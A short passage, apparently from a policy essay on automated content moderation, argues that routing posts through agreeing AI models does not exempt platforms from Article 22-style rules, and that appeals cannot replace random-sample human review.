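Routing doesn't exempt a platform from these rules, because no person takes part in decisions on the posts where the models agree. Removing one comment may not affect its author significantly enough for Article 22 or its British replacement to apply, but closing an account that provides someone's income might. In that case the user needs a way to reach a person even if all five models agreed. Appeals can also reveal cases the routing missed, but only when someone knew about the decision and cared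 enough to complain, so they can't replace the random sample.
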